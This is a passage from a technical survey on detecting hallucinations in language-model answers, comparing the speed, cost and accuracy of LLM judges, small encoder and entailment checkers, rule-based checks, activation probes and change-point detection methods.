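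Even the fastest model's median check takes at least twice the time available in typed chat. One in twenty gpt-5 checks took nearly nine minutes or longer. With 300 statements, the 95th percentile depends on about 15 requests, so these figures are rough, but every model had some checks that took much longer than its median.

The precision figures also overstate the judge's reliability, because half of the test statements were bad. At 90% recall, gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged about 24% of the good statements. At the same error rates, only about 15% of its flags would be right in the earlier example, where 100 of the 2,300 claims were wrong.

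Developers can save time by asking the tool for less text. It can return just a verdict and a confidence score, or add an explanation and lists of the wrong and verified statements. Leaving out the explanation and lists cut the median time by 40% on average, and by between 18% and 67% depending on the model, with no loss of detection performance. But the shorter result would show only that the contract answer contains an error, not that the error is in the notice period. The tool also reports text as not flagged when the model returns a malformed result, so a product that ignores the accompanying error message would treat a failed check as a pass.

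OpenAI also varied the size of the document store from 1 to 105 megabytes. The median time for gpt-4.1-mini barely changed, from 6.7 to 7.4 seconds, but its AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.802, because a larger store contains more passages that resemble the statement without bearing on it. The median time for gpt-5-mini nearly doubled, from 19.2 to 37.3 seconds, while its AUC fell only from 0.939 to 0.909. The slowest requests followed no clear pattern. The 95th percentile for gpt-5 was 526 seconds with 3 megabytes, 76 with 11 and 645 with 105, so something other than the size of the store probably caused the worst delays.

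OpenAI has since replaced all four models, so the exact times are out of date. By Epoch AI's curve, GPT-6.1 Sol would begin its verdict on a 50,000-token input after about 2.3 seconds, and writing a 30-token verdict at 60 tokens a second would add half a second. A single check without lengthy reasoning could take just under 3 seconds, which fits the budget for typed chat on a typical request but not on a slow one.

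Newer measurements also show how much depends on the size of the model and the length of its output. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) timed an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor as it judged short claims from its own knowledge. A verdict in words took 0.25 seconds per claim. Reading the verdict from the model's internal probabilities took about 0.02 seconds, because the model only had to process the claim once and write nothing. At those speeds, 23 claims in a row would take nearly 6 seconds or about half a second. However, this model had no source to read, and a contract would add to both times. (Small checkers that do read a source are the subject of the next section.)

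*EvidenT* (2026) describes a workplace assistant that checks its source passages before it writes an answer. One model call extracts relevant passages from the retrieved documents, a simple text-matching step confirms that the passages appear there, and a second call writes the answer from them. This takes about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for an ordinary retrieval system. The added delay is modest, but the matching step confirms only the quotations, so the second call can still misstate them.

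### What does it cost?

Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. The times below are for calls made one after another. The systems checked different answers, so only large differences between their times are meaningful.

| Method | Time per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 28.7 minutes | $0.49 |
| BAFE | 7.2 minutes | $0.07 |
| FActScore, automated | 40 seconds | $0.02 |
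| VeriScore | 104 seconds | $0.017 for searches alone |
| VeriFastScore | 23 seconds | $0.011 for searches alone |

The first three rows come from Zhao and colleagues and the last two from Rajendhran and colleagues. All of these cost much less than the $4 that human checking cost, but a popular product writes many answers. At a million a day, SAFE would cost about $490,000 daily, and VeriScore's searches alone would cost about $17,000. OpenAI also charges for document searches on top of the model's tokens.

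Part of the expense comes from repeating the same instructions in every call. Song and colleagues estimated that the fixed instructions for two of SAFE's steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at GPT-4's prices, excluding the text to be checked. Checking also generates far more text than answering. In tests by Wang and colleagues, VeriScore with GPT-5.1 processed about 46,000 tokens per answer and generated 7,150, more than eleven times the roughly 620 tokens in an average answer.

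## Can a small, specialised checker keep up?

Small checkers are fast enough for typed chat, and some are fast enough for a voice call. An LLM judge has to write out its verdict and often its reasoning, while a checker that only outputs labels or a score can read the source and the answer once and finish in about a tenth of a second. Their weakness is accuracy. In a standard test, one of the best-known designs misses nearly half of the unsupported text.

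### How an encoder checker labels an answer

An encoder is a language model that reads text but doesn't write any. For each token it produces a list of numbers that depends on the text both before and after it. An encoder checker adds a small final layer that turns each list into a label. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, built an open-source checker of this kind, which works in four steps:

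1. It joins the source, the question and the answer into one input, with markers between them.
2. The encoder reads the whole input in one pass, so what it computes for a word in the answer can take the source into account.
3. The final layer gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Tokens in the source and the question get no label.
4. The checker flags tokens with a probability above 0.5 and merges adjacent flagged tokens into one span.

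In an example from the RAGTruth test set, the source says that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer says that it splits "the highest 75%". The checker should flag only the span "highest 75%". Its output doesn't include reasons for its flags.

An encoder checker doesn't need to split an answer into claims. It checks all 23 claims in the contract answer in one pass, so the delay depends on the length of the text, not the number of claims. LettuceDetect has versions with 150 million and 396 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can process 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor.

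Researchers usually report a checker's accuracy as F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* into 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. When identifying individual unsupported passages, the larger LettuceDetect had a precision of 65% and a recall of 54%, for an F1 of 59%. Its F1 rose to 79% when it just had to say whether an answer contained any unsupported text. This task is easier because a checker that finds one of three errors, or flags slightly the wrong words, still gets full credit. The 79% matters for a product that withholds whole answers, and the 59% for one that highlights errors. Passage recall also varied by task, from 62% in question answering to 35% in news summaries.

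About 35% of the test answers contained a hallucination, which is far more than most products would accept. The published precision and recall imply that LettuceDetect flagged about 10% of the answers that had no hallucination. If it had the same error rates in a product where only 5% of answers contained a hallucination, about 29% of the answers it flagged would contain one.

RAGTruth's original labels are another source of doubt because the annotators missed some errors. When a checker correctly flags one of these errors, it is scored as a false alarm. LettuceDetect was trained on the same labels, so it may also have learned to miss the kinds of error that the annotators overlooked.

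### Checking one sentence at a time

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes a premise (the source) and a hypothesis (usually one sentence of the answer) and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Unlike LettuceDetect's two labels, these three distinguish a notice period that conflicts with the contract from a benefit that the contract never mentions. However, the label applies to a whole sentence and doesn't show which words are wrong. Checking the contract answer would also take 14 passes, each including the source.

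Small entailment models can judge claims more consistently than larger chat models. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, compared the two on 40 claims about an animated film. Each checker read a description of the relevant frame and judged whether the description supported the claim. A chat model with 3 billion parameters flagged all 40 claims under a strict prompt and none under a lenient one. The entailment model flagged 11 of the 14 claims that answered trick questions, such as the colour of a car in a film with no cars, and none of the 19 claims that answered ordinary factual questions. The three trick-question claims it did not flag were true. However, the test was very small and covered only one film.

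On a larger test, the entailment model MiniCheck did much worse than the encoder checker LettuceDetect. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Its F1 was 58%, compared with 79% for the larger version of LettuceDetect. LettuceDetect had the advantage of training on other RAGTruth answers, which MiniCheck had not seen. MiniCheck also judged each answer as a whole, and might have done better judging one sentence at a time.

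### A verdict from a single token

A small language model can also give a verdict without writing a full reply. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) describes the VeNRA Sentinel, a model with 3 billion parameters that checks answers about company accounts. Its input contains the question, the evidence, the code that calculated the answer and the sentence to check, and ends with "Label:". In one pass over this input, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The system then compares the probabilities of "Found" (supported), "Fake" (unsupported) and "General" (a general truth that needs no source), and takes the most probable as the verdict. If the top two probabilities are too close, the system can send the case to a person or a larger model.

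Language models usually reason before giving a verdict. Agand trained the Sentinel to give its label first and explain it afterwards, so that the system can stop after the label and generate an explanation only when it flags something. At first, the model learned to write fluent explanations but labelled almost everything as supported, because the label was one of about 151 tokens in each training example and contributed less than 0.7% of the training signal. Agand solved this by making errors in the two main labels count 50 times as much.

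Agand measured the Sentinel's median delay at 143 milliseconds on an Nvidia A40 graphics processor, with a 95th percentile of 218, although the paper's introduction gives the delay as under 50. Writing up to 150 tokens of reasoning before the verdict took 4.1 seconds. Without a graphics processor, even the single-token verdict takes about 10 seconds.

To test the Sentinel, Agand used a program to insert errors into correct financial records, for example by taking a number from the neighbouring column of a table or changing millions to billions. The Sentinel accepted the original and rejected the altered copy in 93% of pairs, compared with 5% for the same model before training. It also caught 84% of naturally occurring errors. In a separate measure of false alarms, it wrongly flagged 18.5% of valid records. If each of the 13 correct sentences in the contract answer independently had that chance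 of being flagged, 93% of such answers would contain at least one false alarm.

### HaluGate: a detector followed by an explainer

HaluGate, which vLLM describes in *Token-Level Truth*, combines an encoder checker (the detector) with an entailment model (the "explainer"). It first filters out prompts that need no fact-checking (a later section covers this filter) and collects any tool results to use as the source. The detector, modelled on LettuceDetect, then flags spans in the answer, and the explainer compares each flagged span with the source.

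| Stage | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Collecting tool results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explainer | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These times fit easily into the 0.8 to 1.2 seconds left for checking in a voice call, and HaluGate needs no graphics processor. The totals are the sums of the rows, which usually overstates the 99th percentile of the whole because the stages are rarely all slow on the same request, although a long source could slow several of them together. With 4,000 tokens of source text, the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds, and the explainer takes longer when an answer has many flagged spans.

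In the Eiffel Tower example, the detector should flag "1950" and "500 meters", and the explainer should label both as contradictions. HaluGate gives contradictions a severity of 4 and neutral spans a severity of 2, and drops a flag if the source entails the span. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes the larger system containing HaluGate, treats contradictions as definite hallucinations and neutral spans as potential ones.

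HaluGate's detector has an F1 of only 59%. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of all hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. vLLM doesn't name the test behind these figures, but they match the passage-level results for the larger LettuceDetect model. HaluGate's detector uses the smaller encoder, and LettuceDetect scored 55% with that one. If vLLM took its figures from LettuceDetect, HaluGate's stated accuracy is for a larger model than the one that gives it its speed.

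The explainer can remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the detector missed, because it receives only the flagged spans. Suppose a source contradicts or fails to support 100 passages. At LettuceDetect's rates, the detector flags 54 of them and raises about 29 false alarms. A perfect explainer would remove all 29 and raise precision from 65% to 100%. Recall would stay at 54%, so F1 could not rise above about 70%.

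A real explainer will also drop some correct flags. Suppose an answer wrongly gives the notice period as 30 days, and the contract gives customers 30 days to pay an invoice. An explainer that sees only the span "30 days" may find support for it in the payment clause and drop the flag. vLLM reports no accuracy figure for the two models together. It also tried training a single model to both find and classify errors, but that model's F1 was only 22%.

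### Google's service and the cost of mixed sentences

Google Cloud sells a similar check as a service, designed to respond in under 500 milliseconds so that a chatbot can call it for every answer. The developer sends an answer of up to 4,096 tokens (here, words and full stops) and up to 200 reference texts, or "facts", of at most 10,000 characters each. Google recommends splitting long documents into smaller facts and labelling each with details such as its author and title. The service returns citations for the sentences it finds support for and a support score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer. Google doesn't report in its documentation how often the verdicts are right.

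Treating each sentence as one claim causes problems when a sentence is only partly wrong. In Google's *Titanic* example, a correct sentence about the director comes before one that is wrong about Brad Pitt but right about Kate Winslet, and the whole answer scores 0.54. A product that removed the second sentence because it had no citation would also remove the correct statement about Winslet.

In a longer answer, the overall score can hide an error. It roughly tracks the share of supported sentences, so the contract answer, with one bad sentence in 14, would score about 0.93 and pass most thresholds. To catch the error, the developer has to look at the scores for each sentence, which Google offers as an option.

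A sentence-level checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept a sentence because most of it is right. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that a single wrong name, date or number barely changes the overall meaning of a sentence, so checks of whole sentences or answers can miss it. Their method finds the best evidence for each name, number and noun phrase and compares the wording, meaning and figures. It then repeats the comparison after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, to test whether the match was a coincidence. They use the resulting scores to train a language model that reproduces the answer with tags around the unsupported items. This locates errors precisely, but it is slower than a single-pass check because the model has to write out the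 whole answer again. At 60 tokens a second, that would add 5 seconds for the contract answer.

### A checker in daily use

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at NAACL 2025) reports how small checkers performed in Microsoft products. The service combines three models. One looks for entities, such as names and dates, that are missing from the source, one is an entailment model, and one labels tokens the way LettuceDetect does. Decision trees turn their outputs into a single score.

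The combination was necessary because entity matching finds too few errors. In a small sample of real errors, only 5% of those that people could check against the source involved a new entity. On 1,400 summaries with human labels, entity matching had an F1 of 44%, the entailment model 56% and the token model 64%. A GPT-4 judge that reasoned before answering scored 63% and took 7.9 seconds. The token model, which was trained on GPT-4's labels, took 1.3 seconds on a V100, an older graphics processor.

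In live use, the Microsoft service's complete check had a median delay of 1.2 seconds and a 95th percentile of 2.0 seconds. That is fast enough for typed chat, but more than ten times slower than HaluGate. The Microsoft service ran more models on older hardware, and the inputs differed, so the gap is weak evidence of which design is faster.

The accuracy of the live service is harder to judge. In a test on 630 bullet points from summaries, the service flagged 25, and a human reviewer agreed with 15 of those flags, a precision of 60%. With so few flags, the true figure could plausibly be about 40% to 77%. When GPT-4 reviewed samples of live traffic, precision was above 80%, but GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the higher figure may partly reflect biases the two share. Wang and colleagues tuned the service for precision so that it would block few answers, and the 630-point test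 didn't measure how many errors it missed.

The service later began sending flagged text to GPT-4 for rewriting. This affected only 3.2% of outputs, so the median and 95th percentile delays didn't change, but the 98th percentile rose from 2.4 to 7.1 seconds. The share of outputs blocked fell from 3.2% to 0.58%. In the human review, the rewriting fixed 10 of the 15 confirmed errors.

### Rules that take microseconds

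When the source is structured data, such as a price list or the output of a calculation, simple rules can do part of the work. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on a system that recommends credit cards. A conventional program chooses the cards, and a language model explains the choice. The model writes its explanation as a list of claims, and for each claim it must also declare the evidence, names and numbers it used. Four rules then check each declaration:

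- the evidence identifier exists;
- every name is on a list of allowed names;
- every number exactly matches one in the data;
- the evidence is of the right type for the claim (a claim about an annual fee, for instance, must cite the fee calculation).

Checking 14 claims took 9 microseconds at the median and 29 at the 99th percentile on one processor core, thousands of times faster than HaluGate. The rules also always give the same verdict for the same input. In the Eiffel Tower example, such a rule would reject 1950 because the tool's result doesn't contain that number.

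The rules check only the declarations, so a number that the model mentions in its explanation but doesn't declare goes unchecked. Exact matching also rejects 2400.0 when the data has 2400.00. A correct number in the wrong place is a harder problem, because the number rule accepts any figure found anywhere in the data. If a contract contained 30 days as a payment term, the rule would accept 30 days as the notice period.

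Fast, consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Gupta asked three people whether 25 claims used only the names and numbers in the evidence. They reached a majority decision on 24 claims, and the first three rules agreed with it on only half of those, about what chance would produce. The rules also rejected many claims for reasons other than false statements. They rejected 48% of the claims by Claude Sonnet 4.6 before any repair. After the model had one chance to fix its claims, all 841 that still failed cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one of them also had a number error.

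Rules work best as a first check on prices, dates and account balances, with another checker for everything else. (A system can also apply a number filter while the model is writing, which the next section covers.)

### Which small checker is most accurate?

Most published results come from each checker's developers, who chose the tests themselves. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several kinds of checker, including LettuceDetect, on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. Their comparison is useful but not independent, since two of them, Kovács and Recski, created LettuceDetect. The smaller version of LettuceDetect took 53 milliseconds on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and had an F1 of 75% on whole answers. The larger version took 81 milliseconds and had an F1 of 79%.

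Rathmayr and colleagues also tested a new kind of probe. Most probes read the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, so they can't check answers from commercial models whose activations are private. The new probe reads the activations of a separate "observer" model while it processes the source and the finished answer. With a 3-billion-parameter observer, this took 60 milliseconds. The probe was better than LettuceDetect at ranking answers by risk, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.86, but worse at its default threshold, with an F1 of 74%. The probe gives one score for the whole answer and doesn't locate the error.

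Simply asking the same observer model whether the answer contained unsupported text lowered the AUC to 0.66 and the F1 to 24%, because the model almost never answered yes. This test used only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. Averaging the scores of the larger LettuceDetect and a probe with a 14-billion-parameter observer gave the best result, an AUC of 0.92 and an F1 of 82%. Running the two in parallel takes at least 198 milliseconds, and probably about 260 in practice.

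All of these checkers are likely to do worse on answers from today's models. Every answer in RAGTruth comes from a model released in 2023, and the checkers already did worse on the best of those. LettuceDetect's AUC was 0.88 on answers from Mistral 7B, 56% of which contained hallucinations, but only 0.77 on answers from GPT-4, 9% of which did. Even the combined checker's F1 fell to between 56% and 58% on answers from the two OpenAI models in the set.

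The type of error in a test can matter more than the choice of checker. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations. Its F1 was 99.6% on errors researchers had told a model to make up, but only 66% to 67% on errors models had made naturally. None of the methods they tested, including a judge built on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 70% on natural errors, though they didn't test encoder checkers. Part of the difficulty is the labels, since individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time on the paper's new test set. These results are a reason to discount high scores on artificial errors, including the Sentinel's 93%.

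The table below collects the results. Only the LettuceDetect and observer-probe rows were measured on the same hardware and the same test answers. The other delays were measured on different processors, and those for Google and Microsoft cover complete services, so small differences between rows mean little. Accuracy is measured per whole answer in some rows and per passage, claim or flag in others.

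| Method | Delay | Accuracy | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (VERITYGATE) | 9 µs median for 14 claims, one processor core | Matched the human majority on half of 24 claims | Undeclared statements; real numbers in the wrong place |
| LettuceDetect, smaller | 53 ms mean, A100 | F1 75% on answers, 55% on passages | Many wrong passages, especially in summaries |
| LettuceDetect, larger | 81 ms mean, A100 | F1 79% on answers, 59% on passages | The same, somewhat less often |
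| Observer probe, 3 billion parameters | 60 ms mean, A100 | F1 74% on answers | Where the error is |
| HaluGate | 76 ms median, no graphics processor | F1 59% for the detector alone | Anything the detector misses; answers without a source |
| MiniCheck | 131 ms mean, GTX 1080 | F1 58% on answers | Which words are wrong |
| VeNRA Sentinel | 143 ms median per sentence, A40 | 93% of sabotaged pairs; 18.5% false alarms on valid records | Untested outside finance |
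| Google's service | Under 500 ms by design | Not stated | Which part of a mixed sentence is wrong |
| Microsoft's service | 1.2 s median in live use | 60% of 25 flags correct | Unknown share of errors missed |

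## Can a false claim be caught while it is being written?

A probe can sometimes catch a false claim while the model is writing it. It reads the model's internal activations, whereas most of the small checkers described so far read the finished answer. It can therefore flag a doubtful name or date within a few words, and it adds almost no delay. The best-tested probes catch about 70% of invented details but wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones. They are also less useful for questions about a contract, because they mostly detect gaps in the model's knowledge rather than disagreement with the document.

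### Why a model's own signals are almost free

To write one token, a language model passes the text so far through dozens of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and the final list determines a probability for every token that could come next. A probe checks for hallucination by doing a small calculation on these activations, whereas a separate checker has to read the source and the answer again. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds and generating the text took 4.33 seconds, so the probes added less than 0.2% to the generation time. The activations exist before the system chooses a token, so it could act before the word reaches the screen.

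The simplest signal is the list of probabilities itself. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability of candidate *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model is about to write the number of days in a notice period. If it gives "30" and "60" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives "30" a probability of 99% and "60" 1%, the entropy is 0.06. Perplexity, a related measure, depends only on the probability of the token the model chose. For a single token, it is 1 divided by that probability, so if the model writes "30", the perplexity is 2 in the first case and 1.01 in the second.

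Token entropy can't distinguish uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about wording. After "The customer must give", the model might continue with "notice", "written", "at least" or "30", and all four could lead to the same correct statement. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for long answers in which the model continues the text ten times from just before the detail in question. GPT-4.1 then groups the continuations that mean the same thing, and the entropy formula is applied to the groups' shares. The semantic entropy is zero if all ten continuations agree, and 0.61 if seven give 30 days and three give 60.

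The extra samples make this much slower. Rathmayr and colleagues cite five to ten times the computation needed to generate the answer once. Checking one detail in each of the contract answer's 23 claims, with ten continuations per detail, would take 230 continuations. Comparing every pair within each set of ten would take more than 1,000 comparisons.

### Confidence is not agreement with the source

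All of these measures show how strongly the model favours certain words, given its input. A supplied document is part of that input and affects the probabilities of those words, but so does what the model learned in training.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested when perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, can identify answers that the retrieved passages don't support. They gave four small open models questions with retrieved passages, and collected both faithful answers and answers with one planted error, such as a changed name or date. Perplexity separated the two well, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5. They then supplied only the top-ranked passage and looked at errors that arose naturally. In the two worst combinations of model and test set, the AUC fell to 0.29 and 0.20,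 which means that unsupported answers usually had lower perplexity than supported ones. When the passage lacked the crucial fact, the models often filled the gap from their training, in words that were easy for them to predict. Supplying a second passage raised the AUC to about 0.75 in both cases.

Each reversal comes from only 100 answers, and in one case only seven were supported, so the exact values are uncertain. But results on RAGTruth, the human-labelled test set used for the small checkers, are also poor. Ansari and Agrahari found an average AUC of 0.58 for perplexity on its question-answering section. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) used token likelihood to locate individual unsupported tokens and got about 0.47, slightly worse than chance. In both tests, the probabilities came from models that had not written the answers, so signals from the model that wrote the answer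 might do somewhat better.

In the contract example, the model could give "30 days" a high probability because many contracts in its training data have a 30-day notice period. Its probabilities would then show no sign of the mistake.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide even to what the model itself knows. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions without any source. On questions from the US licensing exam, the model's confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUC of 0.78. On specialist questions, where it got only 15% right, the AUC was 0.51, about the same as chance (0.5). Agreement among five sampled answers was no better a predictor (0.52), because the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy would fail for the same reason.

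She and colleagues also asked five much larger models to rate their own certainty. These models answered between 31% and 58% of the specialist questions correctly, but the AUC of their ratings was only 0.41 to 0.61. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at signalling its mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, cites earlier arguments that uncertainty-based methods mostly fail to catch errors made with high certainty. This is one reason to examine the activations rather than only the output probabilities.

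### Training a probe to recognise invented details

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates, places, numbers and citations, which they call entities. They chose entities over full claims because an entity such as a date can be judged as soon as the model has written it, while a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

Training the probes required examples with every false entity marked. Several open models wrote long answers to prompts that asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as hallucinations.

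These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Such mistakes make a probe harder to train and its measured accuracy less certain.

The simplest probe gives each token *i* a probability of belonging to a false entity:

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

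Here **h**ᵢ is the list of activations for that token, taken about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list **w**, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training changes only **w** and *b*, so this linear probe doesn't affect what the model writes. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002".

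A stronger version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. Adapters change what the model writes. When Obeso and colleagues added them to an 8-billion-parameter model without limiting this change, a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the modified model's answers to the original's only 36% of the time, and the modified model scored 63% on a general knowledge test, down from 71%. Penalising the modified model for departing from the original's word probabilities fixed both problems, and detection remained almost as good (an AUC of 0.890 instead of 0.894).

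The results for the larger Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Method | AUC, long factual answers | Recall at 10% false positives, same answers | AUC, long medical answers | AUC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

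The probes did equally well on the medical answers, although their training data included none from that test set. On long factual answers, semantic entropy's AUC was no higher than token entropy's, even though semantic entropy used ten extra samples per entity. The trivia column is less fair to semantic entropy because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which removed the cases where its answers varied between right and wrong.

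Asking a model whether a sentence from its own long answer contained a hallucination also worked poorly. The two main models each scored an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68.

### What 70% recall means in practice

In an answer with 22 genuine entities and one false one, the probe with adapters would have a 72% chance of flagging the false one. It would also flag 2.2 genuine ones on average, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a slower check, but it would be irritating if each flag appeared as an on-screen warning.

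Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to interrupt the model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped and declined to answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the share of questions that Llama-3.3-70B attempted fell from 76% to 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%.

Per 1,000 questions, the probe cut wrong answers by 83%, from about 549 to 95, but it also cut correct answers by 55%, from about 212 to 96. Obeso and colleagues consider this trade-off impractical for real products. It might still suit a product in which a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, although about half of the remaining answers would be wrong.

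Some errors also contain no invented entity. For example, a model may write "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" about the wrong person, although the institution and the year are real. The labelling procedure sometimes marked whole phrases like this one, so the probes may catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues did not design them for this.

### Can a probe detect disagreement with a source?

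The web-search labels show whether a detail is true in the world, but they contain nothing about a private contract. Obeso and colleagues state that their method doesn't explicitly target contradictions of supplied text. A probe trained on these labels might detect that the model is guessing the notice period, but it has not learned to check the period against the contract.

The labels used to train a probe can change what it detects. Obeso and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sky CH-Wang and others that trained probes to detect when a model departed from a source document while summarising it. On RAGTruth's test answers, Rathmayr and colleagues' observer probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89 when trained on RAGTruth's labels with the source present, but only 0.64 to 0.72 when trained, with no source, on whether a model had answered factual questions correctly. The two sets of probes also differed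 in other ways, but a gap of 0.08 to 0.21 remained after Rathmayr and colleagues removed the largest of these differences.

But their method is hard to use while an answer is being written, because it averages the activations over every token of the finished answer. Reading a single token near the end instead lowered the AUC by at least 0.10, so the evidence of disagreement seems to be spread across the answer. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also notes that probes score lower at locating each wrong token than at classifying a whole response.

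CORTEX measures the influence of the source more directly. An open model reads the same answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. For each token, the system subtracts one list of activations from the other:

Δ**h**ᵢ = **h**ᵢ(with source) − **h**ᵢ(without source)

A token supported by the source should change in a recognisable way when the source is present, and an unsupported token should change less, or less coherently. But if the answer has already stated the notice period, a later sentence that repeats it may draw on the earlier sentence rather than the contract, so CORTEX also estimates how much of the source's influence came through earlier parts of the answer. A small trained network turns these measurements into a score for each token, and a final step smooths the scores, because unsupported tokens usually come in runs.

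On RAGTruth's question-answering section, CORTEX located unsupported tokens with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for an ordinary probe on the same models. The gap was wider in average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when errors are rare. CORTEX scored 55% to 59%, and the probe scored 39% to 42%. Furumai and colleagues designed CORTEX for finished answers, and its smoothing step uses later tokens as well as earlier ones. The subtraction step needs only earlier tokens, so a streaming version seems possible, but it would have to run the model a second time without the source and would lose some accuracy.

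Like the observer probes, CORTEX can check text from a commercial model. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when they were used to check another model's answers. Checking another model's text gives up the main advantage of a probe, however, because a second model has to read all of it.

Probes may also share the weakness that She and colleagues found in confidence scores. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would end in the right answer. The probe missed failures caused by "capability gaps" more often than near misses, at both model sizes tested. If this pattern holds more widely, probes will be least reliable on questions beyond the model's abilities.

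### How soon can an alarm come?

AUC and recall don't show how much false text gets through before an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) studies this delay with a theory that engineers developed for quality control. Factory operators want to know as soon as a machine starts making faulty parts, without stopping the line for every odd measurement. The moment the faults begin is called the change point, which in an answer is the first unsupported token.

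RAGTruth's human labels fit this picture fairly well. The chance that a token is unsupported is only about 0.4% if the previous token was supported, but about 91% if it was unsupported. Errors therefore begin rarely but last about 11 tokens on average.

The classic detection rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total *S* and updates it at each token *t*:

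*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*p*₁(*X*ₜ) / *p*₀(*X*ₜ)])

*X*ₜ stands for the measurements of that token, *p*₁ for their likelihood if an error has begun, and *p*₀ for their likelihood if it hasn't. A token raises the total if its measurements are more likely under an error, and lowers it if they are less likely. The total can't fall below zero, so a long correct passage can't push it low enough to hide a later error. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4.6, for example, two tokens in a row would be enough if the measurements of each were ten times as likely under an error, because each token would add ln(10), or about 2.3.

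A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a limit on this trade-off. If a detector averages at least γ correct tokens between false alarms, its average delay can't be shorter than about

ln(γ) / *D*

where *D* is the average evidence that each unsupported token provides (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). Itkin allowed one false alarm per 100 correct tokens and estimated *D* at 3.5 for the measurements in the study. The limit is then ln(100) / 3.5 = 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

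This figure is rough because the theorem is exact only as γ becomes very large, and the calculation wrongly treats successive tokens as independent. A different method of estimating *D* gives 2.8, which makes the limit 1.6 tokens. With either estimate, an alarm is theoretically possible almost as soon as an error begins.

Real detectors are much slower. Itkin tested several on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained an error, and set each detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 correct tokens.

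| Detector | Average delay for errors caught | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
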